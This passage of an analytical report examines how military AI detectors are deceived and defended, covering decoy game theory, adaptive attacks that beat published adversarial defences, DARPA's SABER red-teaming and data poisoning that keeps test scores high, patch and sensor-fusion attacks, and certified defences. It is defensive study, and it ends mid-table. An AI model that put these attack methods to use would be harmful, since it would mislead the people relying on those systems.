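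If the sensor catches 95 per cent of heaters, the deceiver's behaviour changes completely. A heated decoy now has only a 5 per cent chance of escaping the alarm, which is worth 0.5 to the deceiver and does not cover the cost of the heater. At equilibrium he heats only about 7 per cent of his decoys, just enough to stop the attacker from striking every object that raises an alarm. The attacker gains almost 45 per 100 objects. The change comes at a catch rate of 90 per cent, where

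chance of escaping the alarm × value of a wasted missile = cost of the heater.

An engineer who compared the two sensors on a fixed set of test images would see a 15-percentage-point improvement but could not tell that one sensor would make most heaters disappear.

This calculation assumes that the sensor's catch rate stays fixed and that both sides know it. A deceiver who learns what gives his heaters away can redesign them. If the new heaters cost no more and escape the alarm half the time, he will heat every decoy again, and the attacker's gain will fall to 7.5. The second sensor's evidence is also a feature whose value depends on how much it costs to fake.

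The two sides may not agree on which moves exist. *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (Zhu, Anwar and colleagues, 2021), a survey of deception by the defenders of computer networks, describes hypergames, in which each player acts on his own picture of the game. An attacker who has never heard of heaters believes he is still playing the first version, where every hot object is real. If the deceiver heats all his decoys, this attacker strikes all 100 objects and loses 25 overall. A new trick therefore does the most damage before the victim learns that it is possible.

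### When faster retraining helps

Suppose that an army needs R days to notice a new trick, collect examples and retrain its detector. The deceiver then needs D days to notice that the trick has stopped working and to introduce another. If this cycle repeats, the share of time for which the detector is out of date is

R ÷ (R + D).

If R is 20 and D is 40, the detector is out of date a third of the time. Cutting R to 5 reduces that to a ninth of the time. The deceiver also has to find about eight new tricks a year instead of six, which is hard if each one is a new type of decoy.

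If the deceiver needs only five days, as he might if he only has to repaint his lorries, the same improvement cuts the share from 80 to 50 per cent. He then needs a new pattern every ten days, which he may manage easily. If he has several tricks ready and can switch as soon as one fails, D is close to zero and the detector is nearly always behind. Faster retraining helps most when each new trick takes long to prepare or the supply of tricks is small. When the next trick takes as little effort as the last, faster retraining mainly makes the deceiver switch sooner.

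Retraining also requires labels, and adaptation makes them scarcer. At the equilibrium of the first heater game, the attacker strikes only 7.5 of the 75 hot objects. If he can find out what an object was only by striking it, he gets labels for one in ten. To get enough labels for retraining, he may need to send drones to inspect some objects that nobody intends to strike.

In the spam experiment, old tricks became useful again because the filter learned from the latest messages and lost what it had learned from earlier ones. Keeping examples of past tricks in a detector's training set should make those tricks harder to reuse, but it could also cause false alarms if the enemy's real equipment has since come to look like the old decoys.

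A deceiver can also plan around how his enemy learns. Ornik and Topcu (2018), in *Deception in Optimal Control*, treat the observer's belief as part of the situation that the deceiver steers. In their example, robbers approach one bank so that the police will guard it, then turn towards another when the police have little time left to react. To find the best route, the robbers have to know what the police currently believe, how they update that belief and how they will act on it. Ornik and Topcu study how to plan when some of this is unknown. An army that retrains its detector on the first of every month, using the previous month's strikes, reveals much of how its beliefs change. The deceiver can show one kind of decoy until the end of the month and switch to another the next day.

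## Why does a good test result say so little about a deceptive enemy?

When engineers test a detector of military deception, somebody has to play the deceiver, so the detector's score depends partly on how skilful that person is. A real enemy may be more skilful and may use tricks that the testers have never seen.

### Testing the system or testing the deceiver

In their paper on the RAID software, Kott and Milks write the output of an information fusion system as

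S′ = F(R(D(S))).

S is the true state of the battlefield, such as the position of every enemy fighter. The deceiver D changes how the battlefield looks, the observers R report what they see, and the fusion system F turns their reports into an estimate, S′. The error is the distance between S and S′. Engineers measure this error to judge F, but it also depends on D and R.

Under the first definition of validation that Kott and Milks consider, a system is valid if

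P(|S − S′| < δ) > θ,

which means that its error stays below a limit δ with a probability greater than θ. An army might demand an error under 100 metres more than 90 per cent of the time. If a system manages this in 95 per cent of games against a clumsy deceiver and 60 per cent against a clever one, it passes the first test and fails the second, although nobody has changed a line of its code.

Kott and Milks therefore propose comparing the system with an accepted standard, such as human experts or an older system, that works from the same information. If S″ is the standard's estimate, the new system is valid when

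P(|S − S′| < |S − S″|) > ϑ,

where ϑ is again a minimum probability. A cleverer deceiver increases both errors, so the comparison should change much less than either error does.

The argument assumes that the software's estimate and the experts' estimate differ by less than some small amount, whatever the deceiver does. Kott and Milks call this assumption reasonable. If it holds, the two errors can't differ by more than that amount either, so the software can never do much worse than the experts. But this takes for granted most of what the army wanted to find out.

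The assumption fails when a trick fools only the machine. Tyres on a bomber's wings, for example, may confuse image-matching software but not a person looking at the same picture. Suppose that the software beat the experts in 70 per cent of test games. In war, the enemy uses a machine-only trick in a share q of cases, and in those cases the experts always do better. The software then wins in only

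0.7 × (1 − q)

of all cases, or 35 per cent if q is a half. The test gave no hint of this because nobody in it used the trick.

Comparing a program with human analysts can also mislead when the deceiver fools both. A program that predicted in June 1944 that the main Allied landing would come at Calais would have done no worse than the German staffs who kept divisions waiting there. It would have passed the test, but its advice would have been just as harmful as theirs.

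In the RAID wargames, the commander of the friendly force had four human assistants in half the games and the software in the other half. The retired officers who played the enemy were not told which they faced, and interviews afterwards confirmed that they could not tell. This made the comparison fairer, because they could not try harder against one than the other, but it also kept them from inventing tricks aimed at the software. The software's estimates tended to be closer to the truth than the assistants', but that result applies to an enemy who does not know he is facing software or does not exploit it.

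### Average and worst case

Most test scores are averages. If a test contains k kinds of trick, which make up shares q₁ to q_k of the cases, and the detector's error rates on them are e₁ to e_k, then

average error = q₁e₁ + q₂e₂ + … + q_ke_k,

worst-case error = the largest of e₁, e₂, …, e_k.

The tester sets the shares in the test, but the enemy sets them in war.

Suppose a test uses ten types of decoy in equal numbers. One detector misidentifies 2 per cent of the decoys in each of nine types and 70 per cent in the tenth, so its average error rate is 8.8 per cent. A second detector misidentifies 10 per cent of every type. The first detector scores slightly better on the test. But an enemy who discovers its weakness will build only the tenth type, and the first detector will then make seven times as many errors as the second.

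Judging a system by its worst case can also be too pessimistic. If the tenth type of decoy costs as much as a real tank, the enemy will not build many of them. A useful test covers the worst the enemy could do with the money, time and knowledge he is likely to have, though testers can only estimate these.

The choice of measure can also hide bad cases. To score RAID's estimates of enemy positions, researchers drew a circle around each estimated position and enlarged all the circles until they contained half of the real positions. The score was the radius at that point. If ten of the 20 enemy teams were within 50 metres of an estimated position, the score was at most 50 metres, wherever the other ten were. Officers liked the measure because it resembled one they already used for weapon accuracy. Kott and Milks acknowledge that it covers only the better half of an estimate, so an ambush by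 the other ten teams would not have affected the score.

Even a worst-case test covers only the tricks the tester thinks to include, and the enemy's best ones are the least likely to be among them because he saves them for war. He may be pleased when a detector scores well against the tricks he has shown in peacetime, because that encourages his opponent to rely on it.

An enemy who can tamper with the training data could arrange a good test result on purpose. DARPA's announcement of its SABER programme includes the example of an attacker who poisons the data so that a model does badly in one environment "while still performing well on test ranges".

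### Published defences and adaptive attacks

In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of a particular defence to design an attack to try to beat it. Research on adversarial examples has a long public record of such attacks because researchers publish their defences and others then try to break them.

Many early defences appeared strong because they disabled the usual attack, even though the classifier was still easy to fool. The usual attack relies on the gradient, which measures how the penalty would change if each number in the image moved slightly up or down. If a defence rounds every number to the nearest tenth before the classifier uses it, moving a number from 0.52 to 0.53 has no effect, since both round to 0.5. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so the attacker's program can't use it to choose which way to move each number.

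An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when calculating the gradient. In the earlier example, changing every number in a photograph by 0.01 lowered the "tank" score by about 2. With rounding, and with numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, nine in ten of those changes have no effect, but the remaining tenth of the numbers cross a rounding boundary and change by a full 0.1. The score still falls by about 2, so the defence stops the standard attack program without making the classifier any safer.

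*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers claimed their defences would withstand an attacker with full access to the model, but offered no mathematical guarantee. Seven of the nine depended on making the gradient useless to the attacker. The paper identified three ways this happens and presented an attack for each.

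Researchers who proposed new defences then began testing them with adaptive attacks, but they often did it badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got round thirteen defences that had already been through such tests. No single method would have worked on all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because someone has to study each defence and tune the attack to it.

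A checklist can't replace that work. Researchers had begun to check defences for five common signs of a useless gradient, and to trust those that showed none. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that a defence can pass this test and still be weak, because the five signs do not cover every case.

By 2025, adaptive attacks had bypassed more than 50 defences from leading conferences, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). *Position* (2025) described progress as slow even against small changes to an input, partly because evaluations often lacked rigour.

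These failure rates do not carry over directly to the battlefield. The attackers in such studies often have access to the model and can alter every pixel, while an army has to alter physical objects with materials such as paint and plywood. But researchers usually make only changes too small to notice, and an army can change as much as it can afford. The studies are more useful as evidence about testing. Competent designers repeatedly missed weaknesses that outsiders found, even in the later cases, when they were trying to attack their own defences. An army that accepts a manufacturer's own tests of a target-recognition system has little reason to expect the manufacturer to do better.

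### The SABER programme

DARPA's SABER programme aims to build an exemplary red team of skilled outsiders who play the enemy by attacking military AI under realistic conditions. According to the programme's web page, *SABER*, researchers have usually tested attacks on AI with far more control than they would have on a battlefield, and such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". DARPA concludes that the security risks of AI on the battlefield remain largely unknown. This conclusion covers data poisoning, adversarial patches and model theft, but not ordinary decoys and camouflage.

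The programme has two exercises. In the first, an autonomous ground vehicle drives cross-country to a destination while the red team tries to reduce its average speed. The vehicle will probably carry ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the second, the red team tries to make small helicopter-like drones fail in their reconnaissance or strike missions. These drones will probably have only ordinary and thermal cameras.

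The red team may place misleading objects in the landscape, interfere with sensors, or break into the computers that store training data. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian says that previous work focused too much on the model and neglected everything around it, such as sensors and data links. But every attack has to work through the AI, so slowing the vehicle by hacking its steering directly does not count.

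SABER lasts 24 months, with four months of preparation, two nine-month exercises and two months to write up the results. Each exercise includes four experiments of about a week each. The first uses existing tools to establish a baseline, and the others, in the third, sixth and ninth months, use tools that contractors develop for the programme. The systems will retrain their models during the exercises, which gives the red team a chance to poison the data.

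The red team starts with general information about each system but no passwords or copies of the model. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the experiments will vary the level of access. A white-box attacker has full access to the model, and a grey-box attacker has partial access. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, and a hidden-box attacker can do neither.

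To score the red team, Bastian uses the formula

R = 1 ÷ (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C).

P is the system's performance under attack as a share of its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the three θs are weights that add up to 1. The programme's target is an R 40 per cent above the baseline by the last experiment of each exercise.

Suppose the weights are equal and the first attacks leave a vehicle with 80 per cent of its normal speed, at a time and cost of 0.5 each. The red team could reach the target by cutting the vehicle's speed to 29 per cent of normal, or by slightly more than halving the time and cost of the attack without slowing the vehicle any further. Both would matter in a war, but an army that wants to know how badly its vehicle might fail has to look at P separately.

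DARPA planned to start the program in early November 2025. In February 2026, BAE Systems received a contract worth 3.9 million dollars and Lockheed Martin received one worth 4.7 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year contract worth 4 million dollars to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. If the program's 24 months began in February 2026, the first exercise would end around February 2027 and the second around November 2027.

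No results appeared to be public by late 2026. This is unsurprising given the timetable, and it is not evidence either way about whether the attacks work. Some findings may never become public, because participants in the exercises need security clearances and DARPA has to approve any publication.

### What a red team can establish

DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a red team's objective as improving security by demonstrating what successful attacks do and what works for the defenders. A single successful attack proves that a weakness exists. It also shows the defenders roughly what resources the attack requires, and they can repeat it after a repair to see whether the repair worked.

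Testers can learn how far a system depends on secrecy by varying the attacker's access to the model. If a printed patch fooled a drone in 60 per cent of white-box runs and 10 per cent of hidden-box runs, secrecy would be providing most of the protection. An enemy who captured one intact drone and extracted the model could remove that protection.

A red team can't prove that a system is safe. Its worst result is a lower limit on the damage an enemy could do:

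worst error over the tricks tried ≤ worst error over all the enemy's tricks.

Suppose a red team tries 20 different attacks and all of them fail. If the 20 were a random sample of the enemy's possible attacks, the testers could be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 14 per cent of his attacks would work. If he had 50, seven could still work, and he might need only one. But the sample isn't random, because the red team can try only attacks that its members know or can invent.

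Two red teams that work separately can roughly estimate how many weaknesses they have both missed, using a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds ten weaknesses, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second team has found 40 per cent of the first team's weaknesses. If it also found 40 per cent of all weaknesses, then there are 20 in total. The teams have found 14 different ones between them, so about six remain. This estimate assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find. If both teams have the same training and tools, they will tend to find the same weaknesses, and the true number left will be higher.

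The tools matter because a weak attack can make a weak system look strong. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that guarantees of robustness may be invalid if the tests behind them are flawed, and proposes a common procedure for ranking attack programs by how well they expose a model's worst case. SABER's planners hope for software that automatically recommends attacks based on information about a system. Such software could help a red team choose among known methods faster, but the team would still need experts if Tramèr and colleagues are right about adaptive attacks. Their conclusion dates from 2020, and better tools may weaken it.

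SABER also lets only one side adapt. Its red team learns from each experiment but has no back-and-forth with the team that runs the vehicle or drone. DARPA will pass on what the red team finds, but improving the defences is outside the programme's scope. The exercises could therefore show how much damage a new attack does at first, but not how long it would keep working once the defenders responded, or what the attackers would try next.

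## Which training and sensing methods make a system harder to deceive?

Most training methods protect a system against small or limited changes to an image. They help against printed patches but do little against decoys, which are separate objects. Extra sensors and repeated observations work better against decoys, as long as the same trick cannot fool all of them.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, engineers train a model on attacked versions of its examples and keep recomputing the attacks as the model changes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form. Ordinary training looks for the formula f with the smallest average penalty on the photographs as they are. Adversarial training looks for the f that minimises

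(1/n) × [max L(f(x₁ + δ₁), y₁) + … + max L(f(xₙ + δₙ), yₙ)],

where each "max" is the largest penalty that the attacker can cause with any change δ from a permitted set S. For example, S might contain every change that moves each number in the photograph by at most 3 per cent of its range. The training program alternates between two tasks. It searches for the most damaging permitted change to each photograph, then adjusts the model's settings to reduce the penalty on the changed photographs.

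If the largest penalty for a photograph is small enough, none of the changes in S can fool the model on that photograph. Nobody can calculate the true maximum for a large model, so engineers use a search that raises the penalty in small steps. Mądry and colleagues ran this search from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and reached similar penalties every time. They took this as evidence that other attacks of the same type would do no better, but it is not a proof.

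The simplified "tank" classifier described earlier, with its 200,000 small weights, shows why this protection reduces accuracy. The attacker could lower its score by 2, and the possible drop is proportional to the total size of the weights, so adversarial training favours a small total. If a classifier used only 2,000 of the numbers, with weights of 0.01, the attacker could lower its score by only 0.2. But it would ignore any useful information in the other 198,000 numbers, so it would probably make more mistakes on unaltered photographs.

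*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured how much accuracy 186 adversarially trained models lose on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny photographs, the most robust model correctly labelled 93.6 per cent of unaltered images, and 75.28 per cent when an attacker could change each colour value by about 3 per cent of its range. That is a large improvement on the 46 per cent that Mądry and colleagues reported for their best model under attack in 2017. But the best ordinary model labels 99.5 per cent of unaltered images correctly. On ImageNet, the adversarially trained models scored on average 8.5 percentage points below ordinary models of the same design.

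Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the enemy attacks. Let q be the share of images that he has altered, and assume that the ordinary CIFAR-10 model fails on all of them. The error rates, in per cent, are then

adversarially trained model: 6.4 + 18.3q

ordinary model: 0.5 + 99.5q.

The adversarially trained model makes fewer mistakes only if more than about 7 per cent of the images have been altered. An army might still prefer it when the share is lower if the altered images are the ones that show missile launchers.

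The deceiver's simplest response is to make a change outside S, the set of changes covered in training. White stripes on a dark lorry alter many pixel values by most of their range, so training against changes of 3 per cent gives no assurance that the system will withstand them.

### Training a detector to ignore the background

Adversarial training also needs a lot of data. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tried it on a car detector with only 780 overhead photographs, and it was unstable and performed badly in every test. They developed a method that makes more use of their existing labels, which mark a box around each car. They black out everything outside the boxes and paste a patch of random dots onto each car. The blackout removes the ground beside the car, which Woo and Lee had used strips to show can influence detection. The patches train the model to detect cars with something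 odd on the roof.

When shown full scenes, a model trained only on blacked-out pictures reported many cars that were not there. Wang and colleagues therefore added a final training stage that included the original photographs.

On 63 test images, the finished detector's average confidence in the cars was 0.92 without a patch and 0.62 with a patch optimised against that detector. The other defences the researchers compared scored between 0.14 and 0.30 against such patches. Blacking out the background accounted for most of the improvement. The strongest variant of the attack they tried reduced confidence to 0.48, just below the usual 0.5 threshold for reporting a car.

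In outdoor tests with printed patches on real cars, average confidence was 0.75, compared with 0.38 for a detector given ordinary training on the same site. The attacker who made the patches knew nothing about the defence, so this result is not a worst case. When camera movement blurred the image, however, confidence in cars without patches was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the ordinary detector.

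These tests concern real cars that an attacker tries to hide. A detector that has learned to recognize cars with strange roofs might also be more likely to mistake a crude decoy for a real car, and the experiments do not rule this out.

### Guarantees against small changes and patches

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within stated limits can change the answer. One such method is randomised smoothing. The program makes many copies of a photograph, adds random noise to each, and returns the label that the classifier chooses most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this label stays the same for any alteration smaller than

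R = (σ ÷ 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most common label, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 90 per cent and p_B is 10 per cent, then R is about 0.64. The proof works because a small alteration shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it changes few of the votes.

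On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49 per cent of images at a radius of 0.5, but for only 12 per cent at a radius of 3. The larger radius required stronger noise, which reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 67 to 44 per cent. Even a radius of 3 is tiny in physical terms. Paint that changes 2,500 numbers in a photograph by half their range produces an alteration of size √(2,500 × 0.5²) = 25.

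Other certified methods protect against any change, but only within a small area. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) protects a classifier against one square patch anywhere in the image. It covers part of the image with a blank mask, gets a label from the classifier, and repeats this with the mask in other positions, at least one of which will hide the whole patch. If all the masked versions receive the same label, *PatchCleanser* returns it. Otherwise, it takes each version that received a minority label and adds a second mask, trying every position. It returns the minority label if all these doubly masked versions also receive that label, and the majority label if no minority label passes this test.

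This procedure always succeeds if the classifier would label the unpatched photograph correctly under every pair of masks. When the first mask hides the patch, the label is correct and stays correct under every second mask, so it passes. A wrong minority label comes from a first mask that missed the patch, and it fails when a second mask covers the patch and restores the correct label.

On ImageNet, the program labelled 83.9 per cent of clean images correctly, and its guarantee against a patch covering 2 per cent of the pixels applied to 62.1 per cent of images. Xiang and colleagues can check whether the guarantee covers an image only if they know its true label, so a user in the field cannot tell which images are covered.

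The second round of masks takes a lot of computing. With 64-pixel masks and a 32-pixel patch, an image 224 pixels wide needs 224 ÷ (64 − 32) = 7 masks in each direction, or 49 in all. Checking pairs could then take 49² = 2,401 predictions. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) use a single round of overlapping masks, which needs 14 × 7 = 98 predictions to cover every possible patch twice. They report certified accuracy up to 13.4 per cent higher than PatchCleanser's.

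Both methods require a limit on the size of the patch. In an overhead picture, a mask big enough to hide paint covering a whole lorry would hide the lorry too. Wang and colleagues add that certified defences are rare for object detectors, and that smoothing needs thousands of predictions per video frame.

These proofs limit how far an attacker can push the classifier away from its answer on a particular photograph, so they do not apply to decoys. A plywood launcher is a different object, and the classifier may misidentify it even in an unaltered photograph. A better decoy makes these methods support the wrong answer more firmly. If the classifier confidently calls the plywood a launcher, smoothing will certify that no small change to the photograph can correct the mistake. Masks will not correct it either, because whichever part of the decoy they cover, the rest still looks like a launcher.

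### Refusing to answer

A classifier with only two labels, "tank" and "lorry", will assign one of them even to a haystack. Out-of-distribution detection adds a score for how much an input differs from the training examples. This score can be the distance between the features the model computes for the input and those it computes for the nearest training examples. A system that can abstain gives no answer when the score is too high.

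Engineers can set the limit so that only 1 per cent of ordinary vehicles score above it. About 1 per cent of new vehicles will then do so too, provided they come from the same distribution. Engineers can't guarantee what share of fakes will exceed the limit, because that depends on what the enemy builds. A zebra-striped lorry would probably get a high score, so an analyst would see a warning where an ordinary detector might report nothing. A good replica gets a low score because it has the features of the real thing, and each improvement lowers the score further.

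Programs built to detect adversarial patches can also fail on unfamiliar images. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested two of them, PAD and NAPGuard. Both did well on the photo dataset used to train them. On other datasets, NAPGuard's detection score fell by half, or by 80 per cent on a stricter measure. PAD often missed the patch and sometimes mistook buildings for patches.

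A deceiver can also trigger the alarm on purpose. Xiang and colleagues warn that if a defence only detects attacks, an attacker can force it to abstain every time. Suppose that 1,000 ordinary vehicles pass a camera each day, the system flags ten, and analysts have time to check 50. If the enemy sends another 200 old lorries past in odd paint, which is much easier than making them look like launchers, the system flags about 210 vehicles. Analysts then have only about a 24 per cent chance of checking a strangely painted launcher among them.

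The consequences depend on how a weapon treats uncertain targets that no person checks. If it holds fire whenever it is unsure, odd paint protects the enemy's real vehicles. If it attacks anything unfamiliar, the enemy can trick it into wasting missiles, and civilians with unusual vehicles are in danger.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, face similar trade-offs. Fu (2026) notes in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* that training on attacked examples takes a lot of computing power and may not work against every attack. Engineers can instead let the model adjust its settings while in use, which adds complexity, or alter the suspicious image without changing the model.

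*VALD* (2026) takes the last approach. A quick check passes most clean images. For the rest, the program makes several transformed versions of the picture, collects the model's answers and keeps what they have in common. This fails when the same mistake appears in most of the answers. In one noisy image of two motorcycles, most of the transformed versions led the model to report a third, so the final description included it. The answers' agreement was weak evidence because every version came from the same corrupted picture.

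Related models also control robots from camera images and written instructions. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that one kind of patch made a model called OpenVLA fail 92.5 per cent of the time on a set of simulated tasks. After adversarial training of the part that processes images, it still failed 58.8 per cent of the time. *CertVLA* (2026) proposes a certified defence for such models.

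### What GARD produced

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme was meant to produce defences against broad categories of attack. When it announced the programme, DARPA (2019) observed that existing defences protected against specific attacks chosen in advance.

The most visible results of DARPA's GARD programme are tools for testing. The programme's web page, *GARD*, lists a virtual testbed called Armory, a software library of attacks and defences, a dataset for studying printed patches in real scenes, and training material from Google. Researchers can use Armory to run a defence against known attacks, vary the scenario and check whether the result holds (DARPA, 2021).

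In March 2024, DARPA's Matt Turek said that GARD, which was due to finish that fiscal year, had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had passed some tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (DefenseScoop, 2024), which reported his remarks, gives no figures for how well the defences worked.

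Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* reports that, in 15 simulated overhead scenes, a patch cut an undefended detector's mean average precision from 60 to 4 per cent. These figures are baselines for the GARD teams' work and do not measure their final defences. According to *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), GARD's seventh evaluation added patches to simulated scenes digitally instead of rendering them as objects within the scene. A defence that passed would still have needed trials with real paint and sunlight. DARPA evidently saw more to do, since it later started SABER.

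### Combining sensors

A plywood launcher may look real in a camera image, but it is cold and reflects radar differently from steel. Kott and Stump (2019) argue in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield* that one kind of sensor data can help resolve ambiguities in another. Combining sensors also raises the price of a convincing fake. If a heater, a radar reflector and a radio transmitter each cost 4, and a wasted enemy missile is worth 10 to the deceiver, any one of them is worth buying. All three cost 12, which is more than the wasted missile is worth, so a deceiver who needs the full set will not buy it.

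How much extra sensors help depends on whether the same decoys fool all of them. In a hypothetical example, a camera, a thermal sensor and a radar observe 25 real launchers and 75 decoys. Each sensor reports "launcher" for 90 per cent of the real launchers and 30 per cent of the decoys, a likelihood ratio of 3. If their errors are independent, a "launcher" report from all three has a likelihood ratio of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. This raises the odds that the object is real from 1:3 to 9:1, a probability of 90 per cent.

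The deceiver could instead concentrate his effort on 15 of the 75 decoys, making them so complete that each sensor accepts them as often as real launchers, and leave the other 60 so crude that each sensor accepts only 15 per cent of them. Each sensor would still accept 30 per cent of decoys overall, so testing the sensors separately would show no change. But all three would now agree on about 18 real launchers and 11 decoys. The likelihood ratio of their agreement would fall from 27 to about 4.9, and an object that all three accept would have only a 62 per cent chance of being real, although software that assumed independence would still report 90 per cent.

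Engineers also have to decide how many sensors must agree. For the independent case, the options compare as follows.

| Rule for reporting a launcher | Real launchers reported | Decoys reported | Sensors a decoy must fool | Sensors a real launcher must evade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 72.9% | 2.7% | 3 | 1 |
| At least two agree | 97.2% | 21.6% | 2 | 2 |
| One is enough | 99.9% | 65.7% | 1 | 3 |

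The strictest rule, which reports a launcher only when the camera, radar and heat sensor all detect it, is the hardest to fool with a decoy but the easiest to defeat by hiding. A deceiver who hides a real launcher from the heat sensor by cooling its engine doesn't also have to hide it from the camera or radar.

In a badly designed system, one false source can outweigh all the others. Suppose that 20 sensors each give a reading of about −2.5 when nothing is there and +2.5 when there is a target. The system averages the readings and reports a target if the result is above zero. With nothing there, 19 honest sensors give −2.5 and a compromised one gives +50. The average is

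(19 × (−2.5) + 50) ÷ 20 = 0.125,

so the system reports a target. Kallas simulated attacks of this kind, in which falsified measurements made a network of sensors detect something that was not there. His remedy is to censor suspicious measurements. In the example, cutting every reading off at 5 would mean that the enemy had to control seven sensors instead of one. Systems that multiply likelihood ratios need a similar limit. A source that reports a ratio of 1,000 in favour of a target will override three honest sensors that each report 3 to 1 against it.

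The Armory tests include detectors that use both a camera and a depth sensor, which measures the distance to each point in the scene. In 20 simulated street scenes, a patch attack reduced a camera-only detector's precision from 79 to 38 per cent. The precision of a detector with both sensors fell from 90 to 50 per cent, even though the attacker could also alter the depth readings. In the overhead test, the attacker could change depth by only 3 centimetres, but the two-sensor detector's precision still fell from 58 to 19 per cent. The detector apparently gave the camera so much weight that accurate depth readings could not correct it. Both test sets are small, and a detector trained to cope with misleading camera images might do better.

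Deceivers are already preparing for enemies with several sensors. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes Chinese companies that market camouflage against radar, infrared and visual sensors together, and inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. Chinese military writers also discuss imitating a vehicle's engine vibration. Advertisements and articles do not show that any of this works in battle, but such products would correlate the sensors' errors, as in the example of the 15 complete decoys.

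### Looking again

A system can also choose its next observation to test something that would be costly to fake. A drone that has found a parked aircraft can move to one side to check whether it is a painting. Seen at an angle θ from the vertical, the top of an object of height h appears to shift across the ground by

h × tan θ.

Viewed from 30 degrees off vertical, the top of a 5-metre tail fin shifts by about 2.9 metres, while a painted fin does not shift. A full-size replica would pass this test, but it takes more work to make than a painting.

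Viewing an object from different distances makes a system harder to deceive with printed patterns. In an outdoor test in *AdROD* (2026), researchers put an adversarial patch on a stop sign and moved a camera towards it. From 20 to 12 metres the patch had no effect on an unprotected detector, because the camera could not pick up enough of the pattern. It worked 78 per cent of the time from 12 to 8 metres, every time from 8 to 4 metres, and 46 per cent of the time closer than that. A system that had recorded the sign at 15 metres could reasonably flag its disappearance at 6 metres as suspicious. Ten frames from the same position would help much less, because a patch that fools the detector in one frame will probably fool it in the next.

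Some researchers train a model to gather more views for itself. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) tested this in a driving simulator with patches on billboards. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) reports that a later version consistently called a green doll broccoli when a patch covered the doll's face. That version also did worse on unusual objects, such as a partly eaten apple. Battle damage and improvised repairs could cause the same difficulty with vehicles.

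Watching a site for longer can reveal activity that a decoy lacks. If a fuel lorry visits a real launcher on 80 per cent of days and passes a decoy by chance on 20 per cent, three days without a lorry are 64 times as likely at a decoy as at a real launcher. The deceiver can send lorries to his decoys, which uses fuel and drivers, or move launchers and decoys every two days so that no site can be watched for three.

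The searcher can also try to provoke a reaction, for instance by flying a cheap drone towards a suspected air defence radar. A transmission shows that the radar is real, unless the enemy has fitted its decoys with transmitters. Silence is only weak evidence of a decoy if the crews of real radars seldom transmit, as is the case with Ukraine's Patriot crews.

Probing can also expose the side that does it. Defense One describes a Chinese exercise at Zhurihe in the Gobi Desert in which one force fired on what its sensors and AI-assisted targeting had identified as enemy artillery. Many of the targets were decoy guns and fake unit signatures, and the shots revealed the attackers' positions. The controllers ruled that the attackers had lost more than half of their firing units. An unmanned probe puts less at risk than an artillery battery, but if a probe always comes shortly before a strike, it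 warns the crew of a real launcher to move.

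## Can a system infer deception from what the enemy would gain?

A feint uses real troops, so better sensors alone cannot expose it, and a new trick matches no past example. Software can instead start from what the enemy would gain. It lists the plans the enemy might have, works out which false belief would help them most, and checks whether the evidence looks like what the enemy would produce to create that belief. The successful auditors in Johnson and colleagues' study reasoned in much the same way.

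### Calais, Normandy and a third possibility

Suppose that early in 1944 a German analyst thinks the Allies are equally likely to land at Calais or in Normandy. He listens for heavy radio traffic in the part of England opposite Calais. If the Allies are going to Calais, the probability of hearing it is 0.8, and otherwise it is 0.1. He hears it. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of Calais is now

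(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89.

A second, independent observation of the same kind raises it to 98 per cent.

This calculation does not account for Operation Fortitude. Suppose the analyst splits the 50% probability he gave Normandy equally between an ordinary landing and one that the Allies cover with false signals from opposite Calais. If they are sending false signals, the probability of hearing traffic is 0.9, because the operators want him to hear it. The same observations now lead to a different conclusion.

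| Allied plan | Before listening | After one observation | After two | After ten |
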